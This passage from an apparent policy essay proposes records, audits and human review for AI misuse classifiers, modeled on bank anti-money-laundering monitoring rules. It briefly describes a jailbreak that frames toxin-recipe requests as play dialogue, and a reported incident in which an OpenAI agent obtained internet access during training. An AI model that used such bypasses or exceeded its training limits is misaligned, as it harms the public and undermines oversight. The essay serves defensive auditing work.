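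The average cost of finding a jailbreak can understate what an attacker would have to spend to find the first one. If testers spend $10,000 and find 100 jailbreaks, the average cost is $100. But if all 100 are small variations on one idea, an attacker starting from nothing may have to spend much more than $100 to find that idea. FAR.AI therefore estimates the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak separately.

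Time to repair is a suitable measure if every safeguard eventually fails. AI Frontiers says that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, so a deadline seems realistic, but it matters when the clock starts. Suppose a bypass releases ten harmful answers a day, the developer takes 30 days to discover it, and the repair takes one day. Counting from discovery would give one day and ten answers, when the bypass actually lasted 31 days and released 310. A short deadline that runs from discovery could even discourage developers from looking for bypasses. The regulator would also have to test variations on the original bypass, because a fix such as Anthropic's for the Amazon jailbreak may be very effective against one technique but not cover similar ones.

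Expected harm is the closest of the four to what legislators care about, and the easiest to manipulate. A regulator could use Anthropic's draft severity scale. If each level counted five times as much as the one below it, one critical bypass would count as much as 125 low-severity ones. A developer that persuaded the assessor to move the critical bypass down one level would cut that bypass's score by 80% without improving the classifier.

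## What records, audits and human review would make a classifier defensible?

No test can prove that a classifier will rarely miss a determined attacker, so a developer needs other evidence that it built and runs the classifier responsibly. Banks have a similar problem when they use software to look for money laundering among millions of ordinary payments, because they can't count the launderers it missed. Regulators therefore expect banks to explain how the software works, test it, investigate its alerts and keep records. An AI developer could keep much the same records.

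### New York's Part 504

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its Part 504 regulation in June 2016, effective the following January, according to Clifford Chance's *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation "Clarifying" Transaction Monitoring* (2016). Part 504 covers transaction monitoring software, which looks for suspicious patterns in completed payments, such as repeated cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. It also covers filtering software, which stops payments that sanctions law prohibits. These correspond roughly to monitoring and blocking classifiers.

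Section 504.3 of the rule requires a bank to document the patterns its monitoring software looks for, the thresholds it uses and the assumptions behind them. The bank must test the software before and after launch, and keep checking whether the patterns and thresholds still make sense. It must identify every source of relevant data and confirm that the data arrive complete and accurate. It also needs written procedures for investigating alerts and for changing the software. If the bank finds a part that needs material improvement, it must document the problem and the planned repair.

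The board or a senior officer must certify every year that the program complies. Banks must keep the supporting data for five years, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Mandates Economic Sanctions Compliance Program*. The department justified these requirements by citing "a lack of robust governance, oversight, and accountability at senior levels" at banks, as quoted in WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML* (2016).

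The 2015 draft was stricter. It would have barred banks from changing their software in order to file fewer reports or because they lacked the staff to review all the alerts. It also warned officers that a false certification could bring criminal penalties. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) describes the American Bankers Association's strong opposition to parts of the draft. The department dropped both provisions.

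An AI developer has reasons to raise a classifier's threshold, since fewer flags mean fewer complaints and less work for reviewers. Raising it is sometimes the right decision, so a ban would go too far. But a developer that raises it for these reasons should at least have to record them.

### Federal guidance on models

From 2011, the main federal guidance on statistical models in banking was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both versions divide model validation into three parts, which also make sense for a misuse classifier:

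- Conceptual soundness: a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data. For a misuse classifier, this would include asking whether invented training examples resemble real misuse.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. A lender can wait to see which borrowers default, but an AI developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer, so it has to rely on substitutes such as seeded tests and red-teaming.
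- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and conditions change. A developer would also need to check after someone publishes a new jailbreak.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review of the model by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the organization to get it changed. An AI company's validators probably lack that standing if they can only send comments to the team that built the classifier.

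Banks should also consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions, because they could all fail at once. The same risk applies to a two-stage classifier if the developer trains both stages on examples from the same constitution. A kind of misuse that the constitution doesn't cover could get past both.

A bank may use a model before validation if the need is urgent, but it should consider extra controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A developer that has to retrain its classifier overnight after a jailbreak could do the same.

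SR 26-2 is much weaker than Part 504 as a legal standard. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act if poor model management results in unsafe practices or violations of law. SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI. It would probably cover a linear probe, but it would not cover the self-assessment method from Zhang and colleagues, because in that method Claude judges the conversation. The agencies plan a separate request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

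The guidance defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. A developer that copied this definition could measure the seriousness of missed misuse by its own losses instead of the harm to the public.

### Testing below the threshold

To find suspicious activity their software missed, banks can sample transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert. Investigators review the sample as if the software had flagged it, and if they find much suspicious activity, the alert threshold is probably too high.

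In a hypothetical example, a misuse classifier flags exchanges that score above 0.8. The developer reviews 500 exchanges from each of three lower score bands and uses the results to estimate the total misuse in each band over a month.

| Score | Exchanges in the band | Misuse in a sample of 500 | Estimated misuse in the band | Legitimate exchanges flagged per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7–0.8 | 2,000 | 40 | 160 | 11.5 |
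| 0.6–0.7 | 10,000 | 10 | 200 | 49 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 60,000 | 2 | 240 | 249 |

Misuse is rarest in the lowest band, but that band contains the most misuse in total because it has so many more exchanges. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 seems to flag fairly few legitimate exchanges here for the misuse it catches, while lowering it to 0.5 would flag about 71,000 legitimate exchanges to catch 600 harmful ones. The estimate for the lowest band is very uncertain because it depends on two cases.

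According to federal prosecutors, US Bank limited its alerts based partly on how many its staff could review. When the bank tested transactions below its alert thresholds, which had not triggered alerts, 30% to 80% of those it reviewed led to suspicious activity reports, which banks file with the government. The bank ended the testing and left its thresholds unchanged. In 2018 it agreed to pay $613 million to settle with several agencies.

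An AI developer that runs such a test should decide beforehand what result would make it lower the threshold. Otherwise, the test may only create evidence that the developer knew about the misses.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

Software cannot flag activity it never receives, however well its threshold is chosen. TD Bank pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several agencies. The Justice Department found that the bank had not monitored 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had excluded most checks and all domestic automated clearinghouse transfers, which include payroll and bill payments. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

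If software screens only 8% of transactions and catches 95% of the suspicious ones among them, it catches 7.6% of all suspicious transactions, assuming that they are spread evenly. It would catch an even smaller share from criminals who knew about the gap.

An AI company may run several versions of a model, including previews for partners and internal tools with fewer restrictions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines the company's safest system and misses a riskier one. A developer's records should therefore begin with a list of every access route to its models and the classifier, if any, that screens each route.

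### Who reads the alerts?

Few bank alerts lead to follow-up by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 financial institutions, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that share applied to all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. These ratios are rough, because one report can cover several alerts and law enforcement may use a report without contacting the bank.

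Regulators have accepted monitoring with a low yield, so a developer doesn't need to show that most of its flags are correct, but it does need enough people to review them. In the previous section's example, a classifier wrongly blocked about 50,000 legitimate exchanges a day. If a monitoring classifier flagged that many exchanges and each took five minutes to review, the developer would need about 520 people working eight hours a day.

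AI systems can do some of the review. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyberattacks or biological misuse, and can connect evidence across several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If an AI reviewer dismisses most flags, people should regularly recheck a random sample of the dismissed ones, or its misses will go unnoticed.

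The same article describes an incident in which one of OpenAI's own agents got limited internet access during training. Monitoring software detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job. Although this wasn't misuse by a customer, it shows why a developer should record separately when its software raised an alert, when someone read it and when the activity stopped.

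### Treasury's proposed rule on effective programs

The US Treasury is trying to get bank regulators to focus more on results. In April 2026, its bureau FinCEN proposed a rule that would direct anti-money-laundering programs toward effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance" (FinCEN, 2026). The proposal replaces one from July 2024.

Under FinCEN's proposal, a bank would first have to establish a program with risk-based controls, independent testing, a US-based compliance officer and staff training. It would then have to implement that program "in all material respects", according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. If the bank had properly established its program, regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious failures to implement it.

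The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the rule would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. The *Quarterly* still described the rules as proposals on October 26.

A similar rule would suit misuse classifiers fairly well. A developer with a good program wouldn't face penalties for a single jailbreak, but it could face them for leaving a whole product unscreened. It would be hard to decide what counts as properly establishing a program. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that enforcement would focus on operational failures, not criticisms of a program's design. TD Bank's decision to leave most transactions unmonitored was arguably a design choice, so the rule would work badly if a regulator had to accept any design that looked complete on paper.

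### An evidence file for a classifier

An AI developer could collect its records in one file. Most entries have a close counterpart in Part 504 or the federal guidance.

| Record | What banks do | What an AI developer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Identify all relevant data sources | A list of products and internal tools, and the classifier that screens each |
| Rule enforced | Document the patterns the software looks for | Dated versions of the constitution, with the law or policy behind each category |
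| Training data | Check the quality and relevance of data | Where examples came from, who labeled them and how often labelers disagreed |
| Threshold | Document thresholds and assumptions | The value, the alternatives tested, the errors at each and the reason for the choice |
| Version log | Control and audit changes | What changed, who approved it and which version scored each exchange |
| Test results | Test before and after launch | All results, including bad ones, with the unit and the test set |
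| Flagged cases | Document how staff investigate and decide | When the flag appeared, when someone reviewed it, the decision and the reason |
| Repairs | Document weaknesses and planned fixes | When a bypass began and when staff discovered, contained and fixed it |
| User appeals | No direct counterpart in Part 504 | How many users appealed, how long each appeal took and how many succeeded |
| Retention | Keep data behind the certification for five years | How long the company keeps scores, text and identities, and who can see them |

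One entry, again with invented figures, might begin with a tester's report on March 3 that a blocking classifier misses requests for toxin recipes when the user asks for them as dialogue in a play. The developer would then write 400 test requests that use this trick and rerun 100,000 ordinary biology conversations to see how many the classifier would wrongly block at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Test requests caught, out of 400 | Ordinary conversations blocked, out of 100,000 |
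|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (current) | 60 | 400 |
| 0.60 | 340 | 1,100 |
| 0.50 | 368 | 2,500 |

The developer lowers the threshold to 0.60 that afternoon. The entry records who approved the change and why they didn't choose 0.50. That threshold would have caught only 28 more test requests but blocked another 1,400 ordinary conversations. The 0.60 threshold expires on March 31 unless someone renews it, so that an emergency setting doesn't become permanent by accident.

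On March 12, a retrained classifier catches 388 of the 400 requests at the old threshold. An independent validator objects that the same people wrote the training examples and the test, and has someone else write 200 new requests, of which the classifier catches 170. The developer adds more varied training examples and retrains the classifier, which catches 189 of another 200 new requests on March 20. The developer then returns to the old threshold.

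Meanwhile, staff run the new classifier on stored conversations and find that 14 accounts had used the bypass, starting on February 21. The entry therefore records that the bypass went unnoticed for ten days, that staff contained most of it within hours of the report, and that the full repair took 17 days.

An auditor could use this entry to rerun the tests and disagree with the decision, but could do neither with an entry that read "threshold adjusted to improve safety."

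Withholding records from a regulator is risky, though a developer's lawyers may still want to write down less or share less. In July 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services announced that Swedbank would pay $50 million for withholding information from an investigation. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candor, not for the underlying money laundering failures.

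### Keeping logs without keeping everything

In the example, the developer could date the start of the bypass only because it still had conversations from February. If it had deleted them after a week, it would have missed the earliest use and perhaps some of the 14 accounts. But the stored records would also include private conversations of people who did nothing wrong.

Since March 2025, OFAC has required companies to keep sanctions records for ten years, but EU data protection law prohibits them from keeping personal data longer than necessary. Logs can also end up in unrelated lawsuits. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

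A developer can reduce the conflict between user privacy and auditability by keeping different records for different periods. A 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Scores reveal much less about a user than the text does, but nobody can check whether a score was right once the text is deleted. For unflagged conversations, a developer might keep everything for a month under tight access rules, then keep only a small sample, including some that scored just below the threshold for flagging.

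Some business customers have contracts that forbid the developer from storing their conversations. The developer can still block harmful answers as the model produces them, but it can't search these customers' past conversations after it discovers a jailbreak. It may therefore be reasonable to withhold the riskiest capabilities from customers who won't accept any logging.

A user who appeals needs to know why the developer acted, but a detailed explanation could help an attacker. Banks face a similar problem because they may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that a bank may still tell a customer that it restricted an account over suspected fraud, and may ask about the purpose of a transaction. An AI developer could likewise tell a user that its virology safeguards caused a suspension and ask about the user's work, without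 revealing the score or the words that triggered the suspension.

Successful appeals also help the developer find false positives. The developer can't use them to measure the false positive rate, because many people who are wrongly blocked will use another product instead of appealing. But if half the appeals from toxicologists succeed, the developer has good reason to retrain the classifier or change the threshold for vetted toxicologists.

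### From a file to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument for why the safeguards are good enough, which accurate records alone don't provide. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical assistant, and the nuclear and aviation industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI regulators could use safety cases to check whether a developer meets safety requirements, and that writing one helps the developer find weak points in the argument.

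OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and feedback. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

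Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The classifiers against cyber and biological misuse run in the same configuration for employees as for the public. When a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if nobody was harmed, and any employee can propose disclosing the incident.

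The September guidelines mainly concern how models behave during training, so they cover customers' misuse in less detail. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a classifier's evidence file is probably the Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced. These reports explain how the company designs its safeguards and verifies that they work. An internal group reviews them and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to release the model. That group could provide effective challenge, but it is part of the company whose product it reviews.

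### Who could audit?

Government testers such as CAISI don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and they may have classified information about real attackers. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and restricted Fable 5, so developers and critics could both doubt its neutrality. A small agency would also struggle to check every update from every developer.

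Private auditors could do more of this routine work, but the developer usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the US body that oversees financial auditors.

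Some legislative proposals include resident examiners, who would see changes to a classifier's thresholds as they happened and could talk to staff every day. But they might also grow close to the people they supervise. Regulators and internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about TD Bank's monitoring while the gaps remained, so auditors also need a way to make the company fix the problems they find.

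Auditors can't verify an evidence file without good access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is possible now, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and can turn its safety classifiers on and off. Comparing the results shows whether the classifier stopped a harmful request or the main model would have refused it anyway. At the next level, auditors spend at least several months, interview staff, examine past incidents and repeat some of the company's own tests.

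An auditor would probably need that second level of access to judge whether a developer's stated reason for a threshold was the real one, and even then might miss deliberate deception. The two highest levels are meant to address such deception, but they aren't yet feasible.

OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The organizations will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring systems and model alignment, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The program has rules for on-site access, disputes and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

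OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a working jailbreak, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. But there should be a deadline, or a developer could keep delaying an embarrassing report by leaving the repair unfinished.

When an auditor sends secret test questions through the live system, they appear in the developer's logs, and the developer could train on them, perhaps by accident. To reduce this risk, the auditor could spread the questions across ordinary-looking accounts, require the developer to exclude them from training once the test is over, and replace some of them for each new test. The ordinary-looking accounts would also test whether the developer's monitoring detects repeated misuse.

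Relaxing a filter's threshold or replacing a classifier can materially change how easily people can misuse a system. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an audit of a classifier at a threshold of 0.8 would lapse if the developer raised the threshold to 0.9. The auditor could allow a short grace period for urgent repairs, so that the developer could fix a jailbreak without immediately invalidating the audit.

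### Can paperwork replace a working safeguard?

The most serious objection to relying on records, audits and human review is that a company can keep excellent records of a classifier that doesn't work. Staff may spend their time completing records instead of looking for jailbreaks, and regulators may check whether each entry exists because that is easier than judging whether it is true. FinCEN's complaint about "mere technical compliance" suggests this has already happened in banking. Brundage and colleagues also worry that AI audits could become a checkbox exercise.

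Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about this risk that anyone could verify or disprove. The argument is weaker for misuse classifiers, since a claim such as "this version catches 95% of these requests" is easy to check, but it applies more strongly to broad claims such as "our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level".

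Without records, an outsider can't tell which classifier was running, what it was supposed to stop or whether the developer ignored a warning. The best way to keep records from becoming a substitute for safety is to pair each important entry with a test that could show it is wrong. An auditor can check the claimed catch rate with seeded requests, the reason for the threshold with a sample of requests that scored below it, and the coverage list with a few attempts through each product. At TD Bank, an auditor could have sent a series of suspicious domestic transfers through the system and seen that no alert appeared.
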